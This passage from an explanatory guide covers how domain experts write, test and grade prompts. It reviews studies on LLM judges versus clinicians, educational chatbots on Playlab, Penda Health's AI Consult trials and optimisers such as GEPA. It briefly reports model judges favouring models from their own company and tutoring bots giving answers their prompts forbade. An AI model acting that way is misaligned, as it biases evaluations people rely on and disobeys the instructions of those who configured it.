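
Once the nurse knows both shares, they can estimate how many sheets are faulty in a much larger batch that nobody has read:

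share faulty = (share the judge fails − share of good sheets wrongly failed) / (share of faults caught − share of good sheets wrongly failed)

If the strict judge fails 240 of 1,000 new sheets, the estimated share that are actually faulty is (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 20%. But the 80% figure comes from only ten faulty sheets, and the true share of faults caught could plausibly be from about 45% to 97%. At 45%, the estimate doubles to 40%. The nurse can narrow this range by grading more faulty sheets, for example from early versions of the prompt. Adding them makes the agreement and kappa figures unrepresentative of ordinary use, but the share of faults caught is still useful if the faults resemble current ones.

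### How closely judges match clinicians

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) compared recent model judges with clinicians on a question that needs professional judgement. The study deleted the second half of the user's last message from each of 50 health conversations in a public benchmark. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then replied. A good reply would acknowledge the missing information, express uncertainty or ask a question.

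The same four models judged all 200 replies. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is a physician, graded 50 of them without knowing which model had written each reply or how the judges had graded it. The judges passed between 66% and 84% of these replies. One independent clinician passed 52% and the other 70%. Kappa between each judge's grades and the majority grade of the three humans was only 0.20 to 0.43.

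Afrasyab emphasises that all four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician. But they passed 76% on average, not far from the other clinician's 70%, so how lenient they look depends heavily on which clinician sets the standard.

The deletions also often cut a message off in the middle of a word, and some left requests for rewriting or paperwork, where uncertainty isn't needed. But when Afrasyab kept only the 28 replies to clinical questions with important information missing, the gap between the judges and the human majority grew from 21 to 29 points. The judges also tended to favour models from their own company, so the nurse should choose a judge from a different company than the model that writes the sheets.

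Other studies found closer agreement. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), the best of nine judges agreed with physicians almost as closely as the physicians agreed with each other (kappa of 0.694 versus 0.709). *PRBench* (2025) had pairs of experts and several judges mark whether answers to 101 professional tasks met specific criteria. Kappa was 0.589 between the experts and about 0.60 between the experts and the best judges.

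The difference may come from how clearly the task is defined. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that LLM judges generally did better on well-defined tasks with explicit criteria than on open-ended ones. In the studies that reported these figures, agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% and kappa from 0.59 to 0.88.

A judge can agree well with humans overall but poorly on a particular criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested a panel of three judges on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Kappa with the human consensus was 0.74 overall but ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 on individual criteria. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), judges and two clinicians agreed almost perfectly on whether a model had given in to a simulated patient's demands.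 However, one clinician labelled 5% of the conversations as avoiding the issue and the other labelled 11%, while the judges' majority vote never produced that label. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge against physicians separately on each criterion.

Li and colleagues suggest that judges could handle routine grading and send uncertain cases to experts. This is sensible, but it works only if the judges flag those cases. In the German study, physicians declined to grade more often as questions became harder, while seven of the nine judges declined at most 0.51% of the time. Until tests show that a judge flags hard cases, the nurse should also read a random sample of the sheets it passes.

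### When the expert's own grades are unreliable

A judge can only be as good as the grades used to check it, and experts often disagree. Li and colleagues describe a study in which a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, had three clinicians answer the same 40 patient messages. They estimated that starting from a colleague's reply would save a clinician 24% of the editing, about the same as the 26% for the best commercial model. The clinicians' replies overlapped very little on treatment plans and on what to do if things got worse. Some clinicians thought backup plans burdened patients more than they helped.

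These figures probably overstate disagreement about quality, because a clinician might write a different reply and still accept a colleague's. But the nurse's sheets are full of backup plans, such as when to phone the ward. Before calibrating a judge, two nurses should grade the same 30 sheets separately and discuss every difference. They can rewrite any vague criterion, but the ward has to settle disagreements about good care, since a judge trained on either nurse's grades would hide the dispute.

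Tiredness may also cause errors, though there is less evidence about this. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of the time of day or of an idea's place in the sequence, but participants rated only seven ideas per round, while a nurse may have 60 sheets to read. EvalGen sensibly includes an "I'm Tired" button that ends the grading. The nurse can also work in short sessions and mix in a few sheets they have already graded. If those grades change, the others from that session need rechecking.

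Experts' expectations may also influence their grades. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models, along with a description that was accurate, made it sound like a stronger model, or made it sound like a weaker one. Before using the model, people who read the stronger description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who read the weaker one. The gap was smaller but still present after three tasks, which included writing a message and inventing acronyms. The description didn't affect the quality of people's work, which depended on the model's actual ability.

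Changes in people's ratings also tracked whether the model had met their expectations, but were almost unrelated to the quality of the work. This is less surprising given that the ratings and the reports about expectations both came from the same people's impressions. The participants were online workers rather than experts, and they rated a model as a whole. A nurse checking whether a sheet mentions the dressing has much less room for bias, but someone who has just read that a new model is better could easily be generous about its tone or clarity. Shuffling the sheets, as when comparing two versions of a prompt, hides which model wrote each one. The nurse should also grade them before seeing the judge's grades.

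## How expert-written prompts perform in real use

Tests and grades only predict how a prompt will perform once other people use it. To check the prediction, researchers need the prompt, its author's tests and the conversations that followed. Playlab, the no-code platform for educators, stores all three, and two studies from autumn 2026 analyse its records.

### Two studies of the same chatbots

In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined chatbots that 87 higher-education educators built during an online course on AI. The course taught them to write prompts and evaluate outputs. Everyone had to build a chatbot, but sharing it with students or colleagues was optional. *EduWild* covers the same course over the same period, February 2025 to July 2026, and the two papers have authors in common. Because both papers describe largely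 the same conversations, their findings can't independently confirm each other.

Xiao and colleagues report 214 chatbots, 36 that reached end users, and 902 end-user conversations, while *EduWild* reports 217, 35 and 900. *EduWild* began with 224 chatbots and 1,744 conversations, then removed six chatbots and four conversations from the researchers' own testing, one chatbot with no clear educational purpose and its eight conversations, and six empty conversations. That left 217 chatbots and 1,726 conversations. Xiao and colleagues have 1,740 conversations, which is the original total minus the researchers' four, so they probably kept the other 14. They don't explain how they arrived at 214 chatbots.

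The five busiest chatbots accounted for 56% of end-user conversations, and half of the released chatbots had fewer than ten conversations each. Percentages of all conversations therefore mostly reflect a few prompts.

### What the educators wrote and tested

The course supplied a prompt template, and 27 of the 214 chatbots still had it unedited. The other 187 prompts all said what the chatbot should do, but they set limits less consistently. Xiao and colleagues found that 57% included some constraint on accuracy or scope, 33% told the bot to withhold direct answers, and 10% addressed the risk of the model making things up. Fewer than 2% mentioned confidentiality. Some of these omissions were sensible, since about a third of the bots were for educators, and a bot that helps a lecturer draft learning objectives has no reason to withhold answers.

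The template strongly influenced what educators wrote. It had places for the bot's role, its context and the steps it should follow, and each of these appeared in at least 87% of prompts. The course taught educators to include worked examples, but the template had no place for them, and only 31% of prompts contained any. Most educators who didn't write their own instructions on style left the template's stock line, "Provide clear and concise responses", unchanged. The template also covered prohibitions, but only half of the prompts contained any written by the educator.

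The educators refined 14% of the bots repeatedly in response to what they saw in tests. They ran a few checks on another 29%, chatted casually with 39%, and did no real testing on 19%. The median educator held three test conversations. For 61% of the tested bots, the author did all the testing in one day, before release. These habits resemble those of the beginners with the cooking chatbot, although the educators had taken a course. Playlab keeps no edit history, so the researchers inferred refinement from the conversations and may have missed educators who revised a prompt without chatting to the bot much.

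Xiao and colleagues listed each kind of use that each released bot received and checked whether the bot's author had already tried it on that bot during testing. Authors had tried 91% of the ordinary uses, but only six of the 23 uses (26%) that the researchers call adversarial. With so few cases, the true share for adversarial uses could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 48%, but even the top of that range is far below 91%.

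"Adversarial" here includes a lot of everyday student behaviour, such as asking for the answer, asking the bot to write the assignment and asking how to avoid being caught using AI, as well as deliberate attempts to get around the bot's rules. Users asked for answers on eight of the bots, but the educators who wrote them had tried this on only two. They seem to have tested their bots by playing a cooperative student.

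Bots that were tested more did not fail noticeably less often. Across the 36 released bots, the rank correlation between the number of test conversations and the failure rate was 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. This is only weak evidence that testing doesn't help. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.4, so the data are consistent with a moderate benefit from testing, no benefit, or even harm. A study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a relationship only if the true correlation were about 0.45 or stronger.

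Two other problems could hide a benefit from testing. Failure rates are very uncertain for bots with only a few conversations, which makes any correlation look weaker. Authors may also have tested a bot more because it was hard to get right. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the authors tested the wrong things, which fits the coverage figures. Checking this would require comparing bots whose authors tried adversarial requests with bots whose authors didn't, and there are too few of either here.

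### When students ask for the answer

Giving answers away made up 38% of the failures that end users encountered, compared with 4% of those in the authors' own tests. Xiao and colleagues report that 92% of these end-user failures came from bots whose prompts told them not to give direct answers.

The 92% is a share of failures, not of requests, so it doesn't mean that the instruction fails 92% of the time. It is high partly because the researchers judged replies against each bot's own prompt. A bot that was free to give answers would rarely be at fault for giving one.

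One chatbot may also account for most of these failures. In *EduWild*, a physics tutor gave answers too early in about 54% of its 113 conversations, which is about 61 of the roughly 77 conversations with this fault in the whole dataset. The two papers define the fault differently but draw on the same records. The 92% figure is good evidence that an author can write this rule and still release a bot that breaks it, but it is little evidence of how often the rule works.

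*Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers different teachers, students and software from the Playlab studies, so it is independent of them. In spring 2025, 16 teachers in Washington state used a product called Colleague AI to set up 77 activities for 878 middle and high school students, who held 1,479 conversations. The AI gave a final answer in 7.7% of conversations when the teacher's prompt included an instruction against direct answers, and in 16.2% when it did not.

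The line was associated with about half as many direct answers. Colleague AI's hidden prompt already discouraged direct answers, so the comparison is between one such instruction and two. But teachers chose whether to include the line, and those who did may have set different kinds of task. A model coded the conversations, with a human check of only 50, and two of the six authors work for Colleague AI.

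Pressure from students had the opposite effect. The AI gave an answer in 26.1% of conversations in which a student asked for one outright, compared with 12.5% of other conversations. Liu and colleagues note that the AI usually gave answers only after a long attempt to help, which a teacher might accept. Even so, an author should test the rule by asking outright for the answer more than once, as in the nurse's swollen-calf case.

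A more precise rule might work better than "no direct answers". Teachers could tell the AI to wait until the student has made an attempt, or to give a hint first. Only about 5% of the prompts in the school study included either instruction, too few to show whether these instructions help.

### Faults per reply and per conversation

*EduWild* examines in more detail what else went wrong. The researchers defined 29 kinds of fault and labelled 45 end-user conversations by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol's labels for those conversations closely matched theirs (kappa of 0.85), so they used it as a model judge for the rest.

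The most common fault was skipping a step that the educator's prompt required, such as asking what the student already knew or summing up at the end. The bots did this in 53.8% of conversations and gave incorrect content in 10.1%. Skipped steps matter particularly for expert-written prompts, because most current models can explain a topic like photosynthesis without a teacher's help, and the lesson plan is what the educator adds.

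The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest. A judge can spot a missing summary more easily than a subtle mistake in physics, so it probably missed some errors. 28% of the end-user conversations ended after a single exchange, which gave the bot little chance to complete a plan with several steps. The labels also don't record how serious a fault was, so a skipped greeting and a skipped safety check would both count as a missing step.

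In the same records, Xiao and colleagues found that 75% of the bots' responses behaved as their prompts specified. This may be compatible with the fault rates above, because a conversation contains several responses and one bad response is enough to give the whole conversation a fault. By the formula used earlier for repeated tests, a conversation with three responses, about the typical number, would have a 58% chance (1 − 0.75³) of at least one failure, and one with ten responses would have a 94% chance. Real failures tend to cluster, because a bot that has misunderstood a student will often do it again, so the true figures are probably somewhat lower. The two papers also counted different things. Some of the faults in *EduWild* concern a whole conversation, such as never explaining what the bot can do, and a bot can commit them without disobeying its prompt.

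The rate per reply and the rate per conversation are useful in different situations. If a nurse reads each reply before a patient sees it, the nurse can use the rate per reply to estimate how many will need correcting. When a student talks to the bot alone, the rate per conversation is a better guide to what the student will experience. An author who hears that a prompt is "75% reliable" should ask whether the figure is per reply or per conversation.

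In the school study, too, conversations usually stayed on the subject but often fell short of the teacher's plan. Liu and colleagues judged 71% of conversations fully on track and only 0.5% clearly off it. They also rated how demanding the students' thinking was on a four-level scale, from recalling facts to extended work with several sources. In 38% of conversations, the student's thinking fell below the level the teacher's prompt aimed for. The share was 29% for prompts aimed at level 2 and 46% for those aimed at level 3. Part of that increase is unavoidable, because a higher target leaves more room to fall short. The student's effort also affects the result, so the prompt isn't necessarily the cause of a shortfall.

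After adjustment for other features of the prompt, the gap between the intended and actual level was 0.22 levels smaller when the prompt specified what the student had to produce before stopping. About a third of the prompts had no such requirement. The finding isn't from an experiment, but the requirement takes one sentence to write and is unlikely to do harm.

### Correcting faults without changing the teacher's prompt

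The researchers behind *EduWild* also tried to reduce the six most common faults without asking educators to rewrite anything. They built a wrapper, which is software that adds text to what the model receives and leaves the educator's prompt as it is. It works as follows:

1. Before any conversation, the model reads the educator's prompt and lists what the student has to do. It must support each item with an exact quotation, and the software checks that the quotation really appears in the prompt.
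2. The bot opens with a short introduction that explains its role and what it can help with.
3. For every reply, the model receives the educator's prompt, six fixed instructions (one for each common fault), the list of student tasks and the conversation so far.

One of the fixed instructions limits the bot to one new question or small task per reply. Another tells it to handle a broad request in stages of about 180 to 300 words.

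The researchers tested the wrapper on the ten busiest bots. They recruited 200 US college students online, assigned each at random to a bot with or without the wrapper, and paid them to play the bot's intended student for at least three minutes. The table shows the share of conversations with each fault. The trial figures give every bot equal weight.

| Fault | Real use | Trial without wrapper | Trial with wrapper |
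|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped a step the prompt required | 53.8% | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| Didn't explain at the start what it could do | 33.4% | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| Gave too much information at once | 27.1% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Asked several questions in one reply | 21.1% | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Did something the prompt forbade | 16.6% | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Gave incorrect content | 10.1% | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| Gave the answer too early (not a target) | 8.6% | 6.0% | 9.8% |

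The average conversation had 1.406 of the six target faults without the wrapper and 0.489 with it, a fall of 65%. Nearly two-thirds of this improvement came from bots giving less information at once and asking fewer questions. This matters because teachers in the school study said that some students lost interest when the AI wrote long replies or kept asking questions without a clear next step. The wrapper did much less to reduce the most common fault, skipping a required step, which still happened in almost a third of conversations.

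Early answers rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. With about 100 conversations in each group, this could easily be chance. It is also plausible as a side effect, because a bot told to ask less and get to the point may give the answer sooner. In the same trial, the opposite fault, continuing to give hints to a student who is clearly stuck, fell from 17.5% to 0.8%. An educator might reasonably accept this trade-off in a bot that answers questions about a syllabus, but not in one that teaches problem-solving.

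The trial has important limits. The students were acting, with no grade at stake that might tempt them to demand answers. The same kind of model judge that found the original faults also graded the results. Nobody measured whether students learned more. In the documented set-up, the model could see the names of the files attached to each bot but couldn't read them. Four of the ten bots were for answering questions about a course's syllabus and logistics, so this set-up differs considerably from how students would normally use them.

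### Faults of the prompt, the model and the platform

When a bot doesn't work as intended, its author usually starts by editing the prompt. That helps only if the prompt caused the problem. The model may instead be failing to follow a clear instruction, or the software around it may not be supplying the right text at the right time.

One example of a prompt fault comes from a chatbot at Singapore General Hospital. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)*, Ke, Jin and colleagues (2024) put summaries of 35 of the hospital's protocols into the model's input so that staff could ask how to prepare patients for surgery. Doctors and nurses asked 80 real questions and saw the answers only after making their own decisions. The researchers then ran each question twice more, and 232 of the 240 answers were correct.

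The chatbot answered only one question wrong all three times. It advised stopping the diabetes drug empagliflozin one day before surgery instead of three. The protocol's instruction was to stop "SGLT2 inhibitors (eg. dapagliflozin)" for three days. Empagliflozin is also an SGLT2 inhibitor, but the instruction didn't name it. After the researchers added its name and the words "all other drugs in the same family", the next three answers were correct.

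An anaesthetist would have understood the original line, so its author had no reason to think it was unclear. The repeated runs made the cause easy to find. Four other questions got both right and wrong answers from the same text, which points more towards the model's variability. However, a consistent fault doesn't always come from the prompt, since a model can also consistently fail to follow a clear rule.

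Platform faults are harder for an author to find alone. Xiao and colleagues report that end users encountered hidden messages and timeouts that never appeared in the authors' tests. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. It worked well in testing but slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, so some warnings came too late to be useful. The team discovered this by watching clinicians at work, and engineers had to rewrite part of the software because no change to the prompt would have helped.

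| Likely source | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The same mistake on nearly every run, where the text is vague, silent or contradictory | Reword the line and run the same input again |
| Model | Output that breaks a clear instruction, often only on some runs | Rerun the prompt unchanged, then try another model |
| Platform | Replies that are late, cut off or missing, or that ignore an attached file | Compare the text the model received with what the author and user entered |

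These checks can't always give a clear answer. The wrapper in *EduWild* used the same models as the original bots and reduced their faults just by adding text. The models could therefore follow many of the instructions they had been breaking, if software restated them before every reply. Whether the prompt or the model was originally at fault depends partly on how "fault" is defined. In either case, rewording or repeating a rule is worth trying before an author gives up on it.

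The researchers didn't rerun the failed conversations from either Playlab study with different wording or another model, so it's unclear how many failures came from each source. When bots gave away answers they had been told to withhold, the model seems to be at fault, though some of those prompts may also have asked the bot to explain things fully, which would give the model conflicting instructions.

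### A clinical tool tested on patients

AI Consult is also the best-tested example outside education. Penda's clinical quality team wrote the specifications and tested the tool with the company's IT staff before release. The supplier of Penda's medical records software helped build it. The prompt contains local context, a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of when to give each of three ratings. Green means no concern, yellow is a warning the clinician can choose to read, and red is a warning they must acknowledge before continuing.

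Korom and colleagues report that they decided what deserved a red warning mostly by writing prompts. Early versions gave too many red warnings about gaps in a patient's history. The warnings weren't unreasonable, but clinicians couldn't have dealt with them all without changing how they worked, so the team set a more lenient standard. For missing vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure, the team added examples to make sure a red warning always appeared. Clinicians later reported that the tool was asking for tests their clinics didn't offer, and the team corrected that too. Making these decisions well required knowing the clinics.

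Penda then gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. The study covered 39,849 visits. Outside doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

In a later randomised trial of patient outcomes, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured AI Consult, but not by enough to rule out chance. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer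 treatment failures per 1,000 patients with AI Consult to one more.

Experts who read 2,000 of the records did rate the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly in the AI Consult group. This agrees with the earlier study, but both relied on what clinicians had written down. A tool that flags incomplete notes will lead clinicians to write more complete ones, which can make the same care look better. The trial is therefore good evidence that the tool improved records, but only weak evidence that patients' health improved as a result.

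The experts also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. They judged 92% fully or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. Clinicians could therefore reject a faulty warning, whereas a student working alone with a Playlab tutor has no trained person to check a faulty reply.

The trial tested the prompt, the model, the software and the clinicians' reactions together. Nobody received the same tool with a prompt written by a programmer without clinical help, so the results can't show how much the experts' wording contributed. None of the other studies made that comparison either.

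PEACH is a second reason not to treat accurate output as proof of benefit. In a randomised trial with doctors at the same hospital, Ke, Yang Ong and colleagues (2025) found that PEACH didn't significantly reduce total documentation time, although some subgroups saved time. The comparison is imperfect. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a critical review, notes that in 26 of the 272 consultations, doctors who were meant to use PEACH didn't, and the analysis counted them in the group without it.

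## Sharing the work with developers and automatic optimisers

Penda's clinical team could decide which mistakes deserved a red warning, but needed engineers to make the warnings arrive on time. Most projects that reach users need both kinds of work, so someone has to decide who writes the prompt, who may change it and who releases it.

### Four ways to divide the work

The simplest arrangement is for the expert to edit the live prompt. An expert who notices a fault can then fix it within minutes, without explaining to an engineer why "normal" is a dangerous word on a discharge sheet. This works well when the prompt has few users, someone reads the output before acting on it, and the platform keeps old versions. It becomes risky when other software depends on the wording. Suppose the hospital's developers have written code that holds back any sheet containing MEDICATION LIST MISSING. If the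 nurse changes that phrase in the prompt to the friendlier "No medicines list found", the code will let those sheets through to patients.

If the expert drafts the prompt and a developer releases it, the developer can catch that kind of mistake, run the full test set and restore the old version if something breaks. This is the better choice once people receive outputs that no professional has read. It is slower. A developer who tidies a sentence may also change its clinical meaning, so the expert should approve the exact text that goes live. Developers also find it hard to predict what an edit will do. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 50 things that developers need to know when they change a prompt inside a program. Sixteen of these, including four of the most important, had no support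 in any of the 72 tools it reviewed.

A developer can also write the prompt from the expert's examples. This helps experts who do a job well but can't describe it, like the physicians who struggled with Libretto's specifications. It also takes little of their time if good past work exists. But an example contains the expert's decision without the reason for it, so the developer may infer the wrong rule.

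Finally, software can optimise the prompt against the expert's grades. It can try far more versions than a person would, and it works best when each case has a definite right answer, such as a patient's cancer stage. It is poorly suited to tasks where an expert has to read every output, because the grading takes too long. At two minutes a sheet, the nurse would need 33 hours to grade 20 versions on 50 patients, unless a calibrated model judge did most of the grading.

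A project can move between these arrangements. The nurse could sensibly edit the prompt alone while nurses check every sheet, then hand responsibility for releases to a developer before patients start receiving sheets directly.

### Twelve weeks with a team building a teaching chatbot

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which developers worked mainly from experts' examples. One of the researchers joined the team, at a private US university, from June to August 2025 and observed it for about 71 hours. Three developers were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. The experts were mostly consultants at the university's teaching centre, who give this advice in person. The team used their material mainly to fine-tune a model, which means adjusting its weights with further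 training. The experts didn't edit the chatbot's prompt.

The developers first hoped to record real consultations, but dropped the idea because recording would require consent, might put lecturers off and could damage their trust in the service. Next they staged consultations with four participants, but this produced too little text, and it was full of fillers that took a lot of work to remove. They then built a chatbot that played a lecturer with a problem, and paid 18 experts to type advice to it. This produced more than 130 conversations, still too few for training, so the team generated 1,000 synthetic conversations modelled on them. The developers didn't have time to evaluate the synthetic conversations directly, so they looked only at what the model produced after training on them.

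Each workaround was reasonable, but each took the data further from a real consultation. Experts said short typed answers didn't fully convey their reasoning. In person, lecturers sometimes confide problems that could harm their careers. Consultants have to handle these with care, and a simulated lecturer gives them little chance to show it. The work was also tiring, and one expert could manage only two or three conversations at a time because the problems kept repeating. Anything missing from the 130 conversations was probably missing from the 1,000 as well.

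The experts also helped write criteria for a model judge in three 90-minute workshops. Some lost track of whether they were meant to assess the chatbot or the criteria. They couldn't change a criterion and immediately see the judge's new scores, so they made mostly small edits. The team also asked experts to grade the chatbot's conversations, but the task was so tedious that the developers took it over. The developers believed the workshops had taught them how an expert would grade, and they could have tested this by grading 30 conversations that an expert had also graded.

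The developers also looked for criteria that separated their model from its competitor. The technical lead reasoned that a criterion might not be important if most of the scores on it were perfect. That makes sense for choosing between two models, but it is a bad reason to drop a safety requirement, because a criterion that every output meets today may reveal a regression later.

Some experts worried about what would happen to their knowledge. One described giving the simulator "all my tips and tricks" while it was trying to take over the job. They joined partly because they trusted their own university, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a company. Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts beforehand how a team will use their contributions, and asking them to review synthetic examples. Reviewing even a random 50 of the 1,000 conversations would have given the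 experts a chance to spot bad advice before the model was trained on it.

The study covers one team and ends before the chatbot's release, so it can't show how much the lost detail affected the advice lecturers got. It does suggest an easy precaution when handing examples to a developer, which is to write a sentence under each one explaining why the answer is right.

### LLARS, a shared workspace

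Some of these problems arise because experts and developers work in different places, with prompts in one document and outputs in another. Steigerwald, Stieler and colleagues (2026), in *LLARS*, present an open-source platform that puts the whole job in one place. They built it with social scientists and counsellors, and teams use it in research on online counselling. It has three parts:

- **A shared editor.** Experts and developers can type in the same prompt at once. The prompt consists of blocks, each with its own history, so a team can undo a change to one block and leave the others alone. Placeholders mark where the software will insert data, such as a client's emails, and one click runs the prompt on a sample.
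- **Batch runs.** The platform runs every chosen prompt with every chosen model on every case. With two prompts, two models and 50 email threads, that makes 200 outputs. It estimates the cost first and can pause a job that goes over budget.
- **Blind grading.** People and model judges grade the outputs in random order, without seeing which prompt or model produced them. The platform calculates how well the graders agree and ranks the combinations of prompt and model.

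The researchers interviewed six domain experts and three developers. The experts found the platform intuitive and said testing prompts directly gave them a feel for how to phrase a task. The developers liked having prompts, data and outputs in one place. Both groups said the shared workspace "finally enabled us to work together" and reported saving considerable time.

These interviews are decent evidence that people like using LLARS, though the people who built it also reported the findings. They provide almost no evidence about the quality of the outputs. A team can enjoy writing a prompt together and still produce one that leads the model to give a distressed client bad advice. The time savings are also impressions and were not measured. A better test would randomly assign teams to use LLARS or their usual documents, then have counsellors grade the outputs without knowing which method produced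 them.

LLARS could supply the grading for such a test. In an earlier project, five professionals and a model judge used it to rate 253 email subject lines from 11 models, though that project compared models rather than ways of working. A test graded on LLARS would be limited to single replies, which are all the platform handles so far.

### How automatic prompt optimisation works

In automatic prompt optimisation, software takes over the cycle of writing, running, reading and revising. The details vary, but a typical optimiser works as follows:

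1. The expert supplies cases with the right answers, or a way of scoring outputs. The team splits the cases into a training set, a selection set and a final test set.
2. The software runs a starting prompt on some training cases and scores the outputs.
3. It gives a model the prompt and the failed cases, and asks for one or more revised prompts.
4. It scores the revised prompts on the selection set and keeps the best.
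5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the scores stop rising or the budget runs out.
6. It runs the winning prompt on the test set, which has played no part so far.

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) used this method with 100 to 300 cases, half for training and half for selection, and stopped after three rounds. Keeping the two sets separate matters for the same reason as when a person revises a prompt. In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026), for example, the model that rewrites the prompt is never given the selection cases, so it can't copy their answers into the prompt.

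GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent optimiser, differs from simpler methods mainly in which prompts it keeps revising. An optimiser that always revises the top-scoring prompt can get stuck. Suppose one version of the nurse's prompt has the best average score, but another is the only one that handles patients on blood thinners correctly. GEPA keeps both, because each is the best on at least one case, and picks which to revise at random, favouring prompts that are best on more cases. In a comparison on four tasks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always revising the top scorer raised it by 6.1.

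GEPA can also use written comments. If the nurse has noted why each sheet failed, the model that rewrites the prompt receives those notes along with the scores. Writing such notes is a much better use of an expert's time than only marking each sheet pass or fail.

On six tasks, including maths problems and questions that require several searches, GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2. An older optimiser, MIPROv2, reached 58.7. With a smaller model, GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100 runs per task, whereas the tutors using PromptHive averaged 30 runs each. But Agrawal and colleagues started from very simple prompts. One read, in full, "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The results therefore show that software can greatly improve a bare instruction, but not that it can beat a specialist.

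### Optimisers against human authors

Few studies compare optimised prompts with careful human ones, and those that do rarely isolate the effect of optimisation. *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (2025) compared a carefully written manual prompt with versions built with DSPy, a framework for optimising prompts. The DSPy versions did better, including one that DSPy had not optimised, so part of the gain came from how the framework structures a request.

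*Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) combined human and automatic revision. The task was to rank the likely diagnoses from a list of a patient's features. Clinicians drew on their own practice to supply the first version of a long set of instructions, which the researchers call a policy. GPT-5.4 followed the policy on 50 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 looked for the step where the reasoning had failed and proposed a change. A clinician accepted a change only if it was medically sound and caused no regression across the 50 cases. Of the 42 rounds, 17 led to an accepted change.

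*From Answers to Policies* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, tests GEPA and ACE, an optimiser that builds up a list of lessons, on the same 50 cases. The table shows how often each system ranked the correct disease first.

| System | The 50 development cases | 320 new cases from the same collection | All 1,193 new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 42.0% | 33.1% | 19.5% |
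| GEPA | 62.0% | 46.2% | 42.3% |
| ACE | 68.0% | 49.1% | 40.8% |
| Clinician-approved policy | 66.0% | 54.4% | 57.5% |

ACE scored highest on the development cases, but the clinician-approved policy was well ahead on new cases. GPT-5.4 alone dropped nine points between the first two columns, so the development cases were probably easier. After allowing for that, ACE lost another ten points, GEPA seven and the clinicians' policy three. These differences are rough, since one case is worth two points in the first column, but they fit the usual pattern of overfitting.

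The gap reflects more than the clinicians' judgement. The policy came with specialised search tools that the team had refined over the same 42 rounds, and the group that built the winning system ran the comparison. A test in the first paper offers a somewhat closer comparison. With an automatically optimised prompt and access to the same public medical sources, GPT-5.4 ranked the right disease first in 44.9% of one collection's cases, compared with 55.9% for the full policy. The policy's own tools may still explain part of that gain.

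The advantage was also much smaller for real patients. The researchers adapted the policy with 50 cases from a US network for people whose conditions ordinary investigations had failed to diagnose, then tested it on 465 others. The policy ranked the right disease first for 19.1% of them, compared with 15.5% for the model alone. The researchers didn't try GEPA or ACE on these patients.

Human involvement doesn't always improve performance. In *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025), 16 social media users built filters for online comments with two optimisers, one fully automatic and one they could steer by choosing which mistakes to fix and approving the edits. All 16 preferred the steerable one for revising a filter, and they found its edits easier to interpret, but the filters performed about equally well. The labels already captured most of what the users wanted, whereas a clinician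 who rejects a medically unsound rule adds information that the labels can't provide.

Experts may be able to write down some of that judgement. *From Answers to Policies* also presents an automated investigator whose instructions draw on how clinicians examine a failure, for example by testing rival explanations before changing anything. On a set of general reasoning puzzles, it raised a model's score from 25.4% to 42.4%. With generic instructions instead, it stopped after two failed attempts. This was a single comparison outside medicine, but it suggests that experts can usefully teach an optimiser how to look for causes as well as which answers are right.

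### Why an optimiser can't find a missing requirement

An optimiser looks for the prompt *P* with the highest average score on *n* cases:

S(P) = (s₁(P) + s₂(P) + … + sₙ(P)) / n

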